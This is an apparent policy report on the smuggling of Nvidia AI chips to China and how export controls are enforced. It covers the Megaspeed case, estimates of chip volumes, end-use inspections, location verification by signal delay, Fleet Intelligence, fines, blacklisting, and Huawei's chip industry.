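In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors have kept bringing cases. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that in autumn 2026 they arrested the owner of a Californian technology company over servers worth more than $300 million.

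### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's resignation

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company and a partner of Nvidia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products, and Nvidia said at the time that it had found no reason to believe the products were being diverted. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed sent chips to China.

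Megaspeed's business makes it harder to tell than in the other cases whether chips were diverted. If its servers stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers used them over a network, the company diverted nothing, and BIS's published advice at the time suggested that it needed no licence. If the servers went to China, it broke the rules, so an investigator has to find out where the servers are as well as who the customers are.

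Singapore's police opened their own investigation in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says that companies under investigation had exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and that the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the companies' declarations. The police needed records from other countries to find out, but the ministry complained that Supermicro had given only limited cooperation and that repeated requests to American authorities had brought little help. Supermicro says it was responsive, according to Mint.

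The police also investigated Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, though not for espionage. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence to show she had committed an offence over the declarations. They did find that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, so they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

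After reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang, whom some accounts called a Chinese intelligence asset, the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked him on 5 November 2026 to attend a closed briefing. He resigned on 12 November, having promised to cooperate with Nvidia's internal investigation, according to ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*.

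Jensen Huang was away from Nvidia for 11 days. On 23 November, Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate him, saying that input from the US government had left it confident that he posed no national security risk (Stanciuc, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, 2026). President Trump had pushed for his return, while lawmakers from both parties objected (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'*, 2026).

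On the same day, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. The company now needs a licence to receive American exports and will probably not get one, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). A listing is an official judgement that needs much less proof than a conviction. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. No court has found that it diverted any chips, and no public evidence shows that Jensen Huang knew of any diversion.

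In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and pointed out that the company's largest systems weigh nearly two tonnes. The guilty pleas since then make that position hard to defend, and a system's weight does little to prevent smuggling when a freight company can deliver it. China's foreign ministry usually responds by attacking the controls themselves, accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. Lawyers told the Financial Times in 2025 that Chinese law allows people to buy and sell the restricted chips as long as someone has paid the import duties.

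### Estimates of the number of chips

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. They had no direct count, so they relied heavily on press reports of individual sellers and deals and judged how much of the trade those reports had missed.

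Journalists and prosecutors have produced narrower figures. The Financial Times concluded in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China in the three months after the United States restricted the H20. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the trade. The 2026 Supermicro indictment covers a single alleged scheme.

| Source | Period | What it covers | Value | Approximate number of chips |
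|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | The whole trade, including unseen deals | Not given | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | Deals that reporters could trace | At least $1 billion | 16,000 |
| Supermicro indictment | 2024–2025 | Everything Company-1 bought | $2.5 billion | 40,000 to 67,000 |
| Supermicro indictment | A few weeks of 2025 | Servers allegedly sent to China | At least $510 million | 8,000 to 14,000 |

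The Financial Times figure assumes that all the chips were B200s and uses the price the newspaper found for a rack of eight, about $490,000. The last two rows use the server prices given above.

These figures differ mainly because most of them count only observed diversion. The first also includes a guess about unobserved diversion, and small changes in that guess have large effects. For example, in the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed about $23.7 billion of sales to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% of its products there, because many international companies handle their invoices in Singapore. Most of that trade was presumably legitimate. If 1% of it had ended up in China, that would be about 7,900 H100s at $30,000 each, and if 10% had, about 79,000, but it is impossible to tell from the accounts which is closer.

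The indictment suggests that the low end of Grunewald and Fist's range is too low. If Company-1 sent a quarter of its servers to China in 2024, that scheme alone would account for at least 10,000 chips. Servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks, about half the total the Financial Times found for the three months that included those weeks. Either this network supplied much of the trade, or the Financial Times found only part of it.

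How much the smuggled chips mattered to China depends on what else it could get. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia would deliver about a million H20s to China in 2024, which had the arithmetic power of some 150,000 H100s. It put Huawei's output that year at around 500,000 AI chips, worth perhaps another 160,000 H100s. If every smuggled chip matched an H100, the shares of China's new computing power in 2024 would be roughly:

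| Smuggled chips | Share of new computing power |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3% |
| 140,000 | 31% |
| 300,000 | 49% |

The true shares were probably lower, because some of the smuggled chips were older A100s, and China had other chipmakers as well as rented capacity abroad. Even so, the central estimate would make smuggling about as important to Chinese developers that year as either of their main lawful sources. The 140,000 chips would be only about 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They could have repeated Grok 4's training run in about three and a half months if they were all in a single cluster. But smugglers sell to many buyers, and few of them could have built a cluster near that size.

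### Could a smaller buyer use the same routes?

A network that can supply China could also supply a country that wants far fewer chips. One per cent of what Company-1 bought would be about 400 to 670 chips, and the Florida case suggests that people will smuggle that few. The 400 A100s in that case would need about 13 years to repeat GPT-4's training, so they would not make a sanctioned state a leading AI developer. But if each had 80 gigabytes of memory, they could run about 50 copies of a published model with 600 billion parameters.

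Yet almost all the documented cases concern China. The main exception is the Indian pharmaceutical company's shipments of servers to Russia in 2024.

Demand explains much of this. China has hundreds of companies with the engineers, data centres and customers to use advanced chips, and the money to buy them. Russia, Iran and North Korea have far fewer such companies. Smugglers who can sell $510 million of servers in a few weeks also have little reason to take a $10 million order for North Korea, which would expose them to much wider sanctions. American investigators do look for goods going to these other countries. In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments set up a joint strike force to stop China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from obtaining sensitive technology, but its Russian and Iranian cases have mostly concerned ordinary electronics, aircraft parts and drone components.

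However, those cases are easier to find. Investigators can recover a Western chip from a drone that crashed in Ukraine and trace it to a dealer, but they have no such access to an AI chip in a Russian data centre. American prosecutors also tend to find schemes that involve an American seller, a large order or a payment through an American bank. They might never notice someone who bought 200 used H100s from a dealer in Asia. Bloomberg found the Indian shipments in trade records, so prosecutions alone are a poor measure of what reaches Russia.

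A lack of cases is therefore weak evidence that small shipments do not happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators discover one small shipment in 20. If five such shipments went to Iran and North Korea in a year, there would be a 77% chance that all of them went unnoticed. With 50 shipments, the chance would fall to about 8%. The record is hard to reconcile with a large, steady trade, but it is consistent with occasional shipments of a few hundred chips, which is all that many of these buyers could use.

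North Korea may not need a new smuggling route, because a Chinese dealer could sell it chips that are already in China. American sellers and officials lose track of chips once they are there. UN sanctions forbid such a sale, but only Chinese authorities can stop it. A terrorist group that wanted one server to run a downloaded model would need a smuggling network even less, since it could rent the server or buy it second-hand.

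BIS now requires licences to export chips to Southeast Asia and Brazil, whatever their final destination, so the requirement also hinders intermediaries there who secretly work for Iran. But an intermediary can instead set up in one of the many countries where chips can still be sent without a licence, and a small order is less likely to stand out there.

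## How breaches are detected and punished

Officials can learn of a diversion from the seller's paperwork, a visit to the data centre, an informant or the chip itself. They can fine or prosecute the people responsible, blacklist their companies or cut off their supply. In the United States, BIS does most of this work, and the Justice Department brings the criminal cases.

### Licence conditions and records

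A licence can limit the quantity, name the site, forbid resale or require regular reports, as the H200 licences do. Inspectors can use these conditions to establish where the chips should be and who should be using them. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) stresses that American controls apply to the hardware permanently, so a Malaysian company that buys used servers can also violate those controls. But a smuggler will agree to any condition without intending to keep it, and a sale that needs no licence has no licence conditions.

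Exporters must keep their contracts, invoices, shipping papers and end-user statements for five years and show them to BIS on request. Investigators can use these records to reconstruct a sale. They have much less access to a foreign reseller's records, and false papers may look normal until someone checks them against the servers.

The government also has only five years to act on a violation. David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, asked Congress in February 2026 to extend this to ten, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. If investigators found a server in Shenzhen in 2031 that a dealer had diverted in 2025, they might be too late to punish the dealer. A longer period would help most if exporters also had to keep records longer.

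### Inspections

An end-use check is a visit to a buyer or to the place where the goods should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can make one before shipment, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or afterwards, to see whether the goods are still there. Its *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, only 54 of them before shipment.

Those checks covered every kind of controlled product, and BIS gives no separate figure for AI chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world added computing power equal to roughly 10 million H100s in 2025. If a quarter of that went outside the United States and every check had been on AI chips, BIS would have made about one visit per 1,400 H100s.

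One visit can cover a whole data centre, however, and an inspector need not examine every server. Suppose a site should hold 1,000 servers and its owner has sold 100 of them. If the inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random from the seller's list and asks to see those machines, the chance that at least one is missing is:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

The inspector has to choose which serial numbers to check and confirm that the machines work. Replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case would pass an inspection that only counted machines.

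BIS has few people to make these visits. It had 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, according to an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). Officers abroad made about 88% of that year's checks, so each would have averaged nearly 150, or about three a week. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* found that one officer was responsible for Australia and all of Southeast Asia.

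The number abroad has since risen to 25, and the administration wants many more, as Under Secretary Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July:

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit's budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

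The first row comes from Mondaq. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give BIS $414.2 million, but Congress has not enacted it. According to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a stopgap law keeps government funding largely at 2026 levels until 11 December 2026. The enforcement unit therefore still has about $122 million a year, a quarter of the value of the servers that allegedly went to China through one company in a few weeks of 2025.

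In *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General studied the controls on Russia and Belarus in 2022 and 2023. It found problems in how the bureau chose risky shipments to check, recorded the results and followed up on possible violations. More money for checks would not fix these problems if the bureau kept checking shipments in the same way.

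American officials also need the host government's consent. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits and for years could delay them with few consequences. Under a policy of October 2022, BIS puts a company on its Unverified List if a check has not taken place within 60 days, and can move it towards the Entity List after another 60. Companies on the Unverified List can no longer receive goods under most licence exceptions. Kurland (2024), then a senior BIS enforcement official, testified that 31 parties in China went on the list in 2023 for failing to schedule checks on time. The threat of listing discourages companies that want more American goods from refusing checks, but it has little effect on a shell company that has already passed on its chips.

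### Paying for tips

An accountant at a server maker or a driver at a freight company may know about a diversion long before any inspector. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay such people. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a person whose original information leads to a successful case could receive 10 to 30% of the fines collected. BIS would have to:

- open a secure reporting site within 120 days of the bill becoming law
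- begin a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days
- update the informant every 30 days while the investigation continues

Employers could not dismiss or harass someone for making a lawful report. Federal employees could not claim a reward for doing their jobs, and people on a terrorism or sanctions list could not claim any reward.

In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegal exports of chipmaking equipment. With rewards set at 10 to 30 percent of the fine, a whistleblower whose tip led to a fine of that size would receive between $25 million and $76 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has offered the same percentages for reports of securities fraud since 2011 and had paid out more than $2 billion by 2024, so such rewards can attract useful information.

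Rewarding informants is likely to work best against big companies with many employees and enough money to pay. An informant who exposes a shell company with no money would get nothing, because the reward is 30% of what the company pays. BIS would also need people to read the reports. Kessler says its officials already have more cases and leads than they can handle, so a 60-day deadline could pull them away from other work.

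The Senate has passed the bill. Representatives Tom Kean and Julie Johnson introduced a House version in December 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement*), but there is no known House vote on final passage. If the House does not act before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

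A chip can help to show where it is. Location verification by signal delay uses a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip, which lets the chip prove its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the version that the researcher Erich Grunewald favours, which relies on trusted "landmark" servers at known places. A check takes four steps:

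1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. And because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, the sum is:

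greatest distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within four milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres of the landmark server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which would cut the distance to 400 kilometres, but a cheat might use a faster radio link, so only the 600-kilometre limit is certain. The four milliseconds also include the time the chip takes to sign its reply. In practice, an honest chip has to be much closer than 600 kilometres to answer in time, so a worldwide system would need many landmark servers.

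A server in nearby Singapore would be enough to check the location of the chips in the Johor data centre. If the operator secretly moved its H200s to Hangzhou, about 3,650 kilometres from Singapore, their replies would take at least 24 milliseconds. No change to the network could shorten that, because a relay can only add delay. Checking chips in Hanoi would be harder, because the Chinese city of Nanning is within 600 kilometres. The regime would need a stricter time limit there, or a second server further south.

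A timely reply proves only that something holding the chip's key was inside the circle at that moment. If a smuggler extracted the key, a cheap device in Johor could send the reply while the chip was running in China. The reply also doesn't show who is renting the chip, as Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out.

A late or missing reply is ambiguous, because the network may be congested, the chip may have failed, or the owner may keep it off the internet for security. The regime would have to decide how long a chip could go without replying before someone visited. It would still need inspectors, but they would know which sites to visit first.

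### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's own tracking system is called Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA (2026) presents it mainly as a way for data centres to watch the temperature, power use and faults of their chips. The operator installs a small program on each server, which sends readings to a service that Nvidia runs. The system also lists the chips and checks their built-in software for tampering. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that an earlier version estimated location partly from network delays.

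The program was voluntary at first. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that smugglers could decline to install the software. Nvidia then reportedly required Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system will let Nvidia verify chips' identities and locations during BIS audits, and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came a day before Jensen Huang began testifying to Congress.

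Nvidia says the program already covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B200s, which have more than twice the H100's processing performance, they would make up only about 1.5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Nvidia has not announced a start date, a method for checking locations during audits or a penalty for refusing. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software gives cryptographic proof of a chip's identity only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The H100s and H200s that many smugglers have traded can report readings without that proof.

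The requirement should make it harder for an established neocloud to sell its chips quietly. It does less to stop a front company that buys servers through a dealer and says they are for its own use, since that company is not a neocloud.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and two months later the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification. According to the sponsors' summary, published by Asianet Newsable, the bill would make the Commerce Department require location verification and make chipmakers report credible signs of diversion. But the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0 in March 2026 was milder, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). It gave the department a year to write rules on reporting unapproved moves and changes of user, and did not force companies to install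 location tracking or a remote off switch. Existing business practices could count as security measures, and the department could waive some requirements that would harm American competitiveness.

According to Eastland, by December the bill would direct the department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced chips sent abroad. Unlike location tracking by timed reply, an inventory system may depend on what the operator reports. Fleet Intelligence might satisfy the inventory option without much change. Congress has not yet passed the defence act that is due to include this bill along with the AI Overwatch and Match Acts. In November, The Korea Times reported that the administration had not endorsed the bill.

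### Objections to tracking

The chip industry first objected that tracking might not work. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, calling the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens that objection, at least for ordinary data centres whose operators cooperate. Nobody has yet tested a tracking system on a large scale against operators trying to defeat it.

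The security objection to building access for officials into chips is that hackers could use it too. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained "backdoors", or hidden means of access, and referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied it, saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

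Most of that statement is about disabling chips, which a location check does not require. The chip only has to sign a number, and the landmark server cannot send it commands. Fleet Intelligence cannot turn a chip off either, and Nvidia has published the code that runs on customers' servers so that they can inspect it. However, customers cannot inspect the service that receives the data in the same way, and they still have to trust the chip's built-in software. Foreign buyers have no simple way to rule out a backdoor, although Chinese officials had no published proof of one.

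Fleet Intelligence raises a stronger privacy objection than a simple location check does. Its readings of power and activity can reveal when a customer is training a model and roughly how large the job is. A rival would value that information, and an American court could order Nvidia to hand it over. A location check using a landmark server requires only the chip's identity and the response delay. A regime could therefore collect only those and leave the power and activity data with the operator, perhaps with a local institution running the server.

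Townhall's other worry is that customers will buy elsewhere. After Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998, foreign makers began advertising satellites without American parts. The comparison is imperfect. Those rules made American satellites slow and difficult to buy, even for allies, whereas a location check could speed up chip sales if officials accepted it in place of a long review. But a government that fears American surveillance may object to any check, even one that collects little data.

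### Fines and prosecution

BIS can fine a company without going to court. The maximum fine is about $374,000 or twice the value of the illegal transaction, whichever is higher, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026). For the illegal sale of one $300,000 AI server, that would be $600,000. Peters considers the maximum too low to deter companies.

Whether the fine deters dealers depends on their chances of getting caught. Suppose a dealer makes a 30% profit on diverted servers and would be fined twice their price if BIS found out. The trade loses money on average once the chance of paying the fine exceeds 15%. That detection rate would be hard for BIS to reach with its present staff, and a dealer who works through a disposable company may never pay.

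Kessler points out that total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Much of the rise came from a few cases. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, paid $95 million of the roughly $108 million in civil penalties for 2025. The largest recent civil cases concerned software, chipmaking machines and car electronics, so they are weak evidence about how well BIS can punish the smuggling of AI chips.

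Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that enforcement agents bring in three to ten times their cost in fines, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. This supports hiring more agents, but an agency that measures success by money collected has a reason to pursue rich companies that made mistakes before poor companies whose business is smuggling.

Both individuals and companies can face criminal prosecution. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison. BIS reports that its investigations led to 65 convictions and 2,668 months in prison in the 2025 fiscal year, about 41 months per conviction. Those convicted include people who sent guns to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela, and one who exported stolen vehicles. Prosecutors must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, and they can try only defendants they can arrest or extradite. An organiser who stays in China can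 therefore usually avoid trial, although he may no longer be able to travel safely or use American banks.

### Blacklisting and loss of supply

The effect of putting a company on the Entity List depends on how officials treat applications to supply it. BIS says it granted more than 2,100 licences under the Biden administration to supply listed companies, mostly SMIC and Huawei, but only 16 between April and December 2025.

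The list also goes out of date quickly, because setting up a new company takes days. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" for a year in November, after a trade truce with China. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that BIS had added nobody to the list between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026. By her count, it added 465 entries in 2023. She also cited a Reuters report that BIS had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. Warren is a leading opponent of the administration's chip policy, but readers can check the nine-month gap against BIS's notices. When officials stop updating the list for diplomatic reasons, smugglers have time to move their business to companies with new names.

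Cutting off future supply may be the quickest penalty. Nvidia can refuse to sell to a data centre that blocks an inspection, and it doesn't need a court or a government to do so. The threat is serious for a company that must buy new chips every few years to keep its customers. It is much weaker against a front company that plans to make one purchase and disappear, and a sanctioned state that wants a few hundred chips needs only one such company. Nvidia also loses revenue every time it carries out the threat.

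### Who would enforce a multilateral regime

The simplest arrangement would leave enforcement to each member, as the existing suppliers' groups do. Dutch inspectors, for example, would visit Dutch data centres, and Dutch courts would punish Dutch companies. National officials have legal powers that foreigners lack, including the power to search a warehouse. But diverted chips usually cross several borders, and each government sees only its own part of the route, as Singapore's police found when they investigated Megaspeed.

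Members could share intelligence to piece together evidence of a breach. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has made a start through new trade agreements that require partners to align with American controls and coordinate on enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) asks whether American intelligence agencies are now better placed than other officials to make enforcement credible. The agencies can intercept messages and follow payments that no customs officer would see. But a court or a sceptical ally may refuse to act without knowing how the agencies got their information, which they may be unwilling to reveal.

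A shared monitoring body can also lose its mandate. For 15 years a United Nations panel of experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. Russia, which by then was buying North Korean weapons, vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October. A chip regime would avoid this problem if no single member could stop an investigation.

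The third possibility is a common register. The manufacturer would enter each advanced chip's identity when it left the factory, and every later owner would record its location and any sale, repair or destruction. If a Taiwanese company reported sending 2,000 chips to Malaysia and the Malaysian buyer reported receiving 1,600, the records would show that 400 were missing, even if nobody had suspected the buyer. Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports would supply part of this information for that country.

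A register would be useful only for chips that members make or control. It would miss Huawei's chips unless China took part, and it would start with large gaps, because owners would have to report millions of chips already in use. Thieves and spies would also want to read it, since it would show where every member keeps its computing power. The keeper could reduce that risk by storing coded identities and letting each government see only its own sites and any mismatches. A register also cannot show who rents a chip, so the regime would still need the checks on cloud customers.

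**A member government that ignores smuggling** is the hardest case for all three arrangements. In an invented example, a country gains $500 million a year from lawful data centres and another $50 million from dealers who pass chips to Iran. Its officials issue genuine papers but never visit the dealers' warehouses.

If a member government allowed illegal chip exports, other members relying on national enforcement alone might not notice for years. With shared intelligence, they might learn of the trade but struggle to prove it. If there were a chip register, the government could confirm false entries, but it could not make the missing chips respond to location checks from a landmark server in a neighbouring country, so a register combined with these checks would give other members evidence that did not depend on the government's honesty.

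Members might use such evidence the way governments do in the Kimberley Process, which began in 2003 to keep rebel armies from selling rough diamonds. Its members certify each shipment and exchange production and trade statistics. Because the Republic of Congo was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for, the other members removed it in 2004 without having to catch a particular smuggler. They readmitted it three years later.

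Members of a chip regime could respond in the same way, by suspending shipments to the country until it let inspectors in. Based on the figures above, the country's government would be better off stopping the dealers if it saw more than a 10% chance of losing its lawful business for as long as the illegal trade would have lasted. BIS already threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, and The Vanguard USA adds that BIS could also put companies in those countries on the Entity List.

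Such pressure has worked before, at least partly. After 2022, Turkish companies sold Russia many goods that Western countries had stopped supplying. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that financed Russia's arms industry. Turkish banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments, and Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024, although its government had not joined the sanctions.

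## A regime aimed mainly at China

Some export controls forbid an act, whoever commits it. For example, nobody may knowingly supply American hardware for a biological weapon, wherever the buyer comes from. Other controls restrict dealings with certain rival countries or their companies, whatever those companies plan to do.

One way to test whether a rule targets rival countries is to change the buyer's nationality and keep everything else the same. By this test, the remote access rule of November 2026 does, because a data centre in Norway needs a licence to rent 2,000 H100s to a Shenzhen seed company designing new varieties of rice, but not to a Kenyan seed company doing the same work.

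A ban on selling chips to North Korea also applies to a single country, but the UN Security Council imposed it in response to that country's nuclear and missile tests. Nearly every government accepts that ban, whereas there is no such agreement about China.

### How far the American controls name China

Formally, China is one of more than 20 countries in Country Group D:5. It was included because the United States stopped selling it arms after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, long before AI chips required export licences. Russia, Iran and North Korea are also in the group, but several other members, such as Haiti, have no company that could fill a data centre with AI chips.

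The details of the rules fit China much better than the rest of the group. The first chip limits, in October 2022, applied only to China, and BIS named it in the title of its announcement. The November 2026 rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, which matters a great deal to Chinese online shops and social media companies but hardly at all to anyone in Iran. BIS also feared diversion to China from Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

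Officials have been open about targeting China. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain key technologies. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in December 2023, "We cannot let China get these chips." John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November 2026 rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years (Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*).

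China does not always get the harshest treatment, though. The easier review for the H200 applied only to buyers in China and Macau. The United States both restricts China and bargains with it, which is unusual for a control meant to keep a dangerous item out of the wrong hands.

### The objection

The objection to aiming the controls at China has four premises:

1. A rule aimed at China removes Beijing's reason to enforce it against anyone else.
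2. It speeds up China's own chip industry.
3. That industry then becomes a second supplier for buyers whom the United States refuses.
4. Other states come to see nonproliferation as American trade policy, and help less.

If these premises are true, a regime aimed at China will be worse at keeping chips from terrorists and sanctioned states than one that China had reason to support. The middle two premises depend on each other, because a larger Chinese chip industry weakens the regime only if it sells to forbidden buyers. The first and last would matter even if China exported no chips.

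### China's reasons to enforce the rules against others

China has its own interests in who obtains dangerous technology, and they differ from one buyer to the next.

| Possible buyer | China's interest | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist groups | Islamic State's Afghan branch has attacked Chinese citizens | Backs UN sanctions on Islamic State |
| Criminal gangs | Online fraud costs Chinese victims heavily | Got Myanmar to hand over tens of thousands of suspects |
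| North Korea | Wants a stable neighbour, and one without a larger arsenal | Voted for the 2017 UN ban on selling it computers and chips, but vetoed further sanctions in 2022 |
| Iran | Buys most of its exported oil | Rejected the return of UN sanctions in 2025 |
| Russia | Treats it as a close partner | Supplied nearly 90% of its imported microelectronics in 2023, by American officials' estimate |

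American chip controls explain little of this pattern. China's official trade with North Korea fell by about half in 2018, as China carried out the new UN sanctions. In the same year, the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods and briefly cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American suppliers. China's sales to Russia grew after the first chip controls, but a better explanation is that Russia lost its Western suppliers when it invaded Ukraine.

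The first premise is much stronger for American chips already in China. A dealer in Shenzhen who could sell a few hundred smuggled H100s to Iran earns most of his income from Chinese companies, so shutting him down would also cut off developers the Chinese government wants to succeed. Beijing could try to ban only the resale to Iran, but it would first have to keep records of the trade, and American officials would very much like to see those records. Beijing has a reason to leave the dealers alone as long as the United States bars the sale of these chips to China.

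### Huawei's progress

China began trying to build a chip industry well before the controls. It set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014 and launched an industrial plan, Made in China 2025, the following year. But Chinese AI companies still preferred Nvidia's chips, so Chinese designers had plenty of subsidies but few demanding customers. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He was arguing against the controls, but they plausibly gave Huawei customers it could not otherwise have won.

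Beijing itself has also pushed customers towards Huawei. After the United States allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, which closed Nvidia's last channel into the market, according to Alleyne (2025), in *Trump Says the US Will 'Referee' Nvidia's Chip Talks with China*. The officials cited security concerns, and pride may also have played a part. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, remarks that Chinese leaders found insulting, according to the Financial Times. That September, China's internet regulator told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, and in November Reuters reported that China had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres with state funding.

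If Beijing protects Huawei even when Nvidia is allowed to sell in China, lifting the controls would not restore Nvidia's old market there. Defenders of the controls take this protection as proof that China would have sought independence from American chips anyway. Critics can reply that Beijing learned to distrust American supply because Washington had already cut it off. Both are probably right, but nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls.

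Chinese suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon were on course for nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share was falling from 34% to 21% in a year, according to the research firm TrendForce, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Chinese output has been growing, but these shares don't show by how much, because they also depend on foreign sales. If foreign sales fell from 34 units to 17.5 while Chinese sales stayed at 66, the foreign share would still drop to 21%.

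Estimates of chip output are also uncertain. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while SemiAnalysis had put its 2024 output at about 500,000. Such estimates differ partly because Huawei was using up stockpiled foreign parts. In 2025 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's Ascend 910C. Once those stocks run out, Huawei will depend on what Chinese factories can make.

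Quality is easier to compare, because Huawei published its plans in September 2025. The TPP figures below are based on the speeds it announced, except for the 910C figure, which is based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of the chip's speed.

| Chip | Maker | Release | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | 2022 | 15,800 |
| B200 | Nvidia | Late 2024 | 36,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 2025 | 12,500 |
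| Ascend 950 | Huawei | 2026 (planned) | 8,000 |
| Ascend 960 | Huawei | Late 2027 (planned) | 16,000 |
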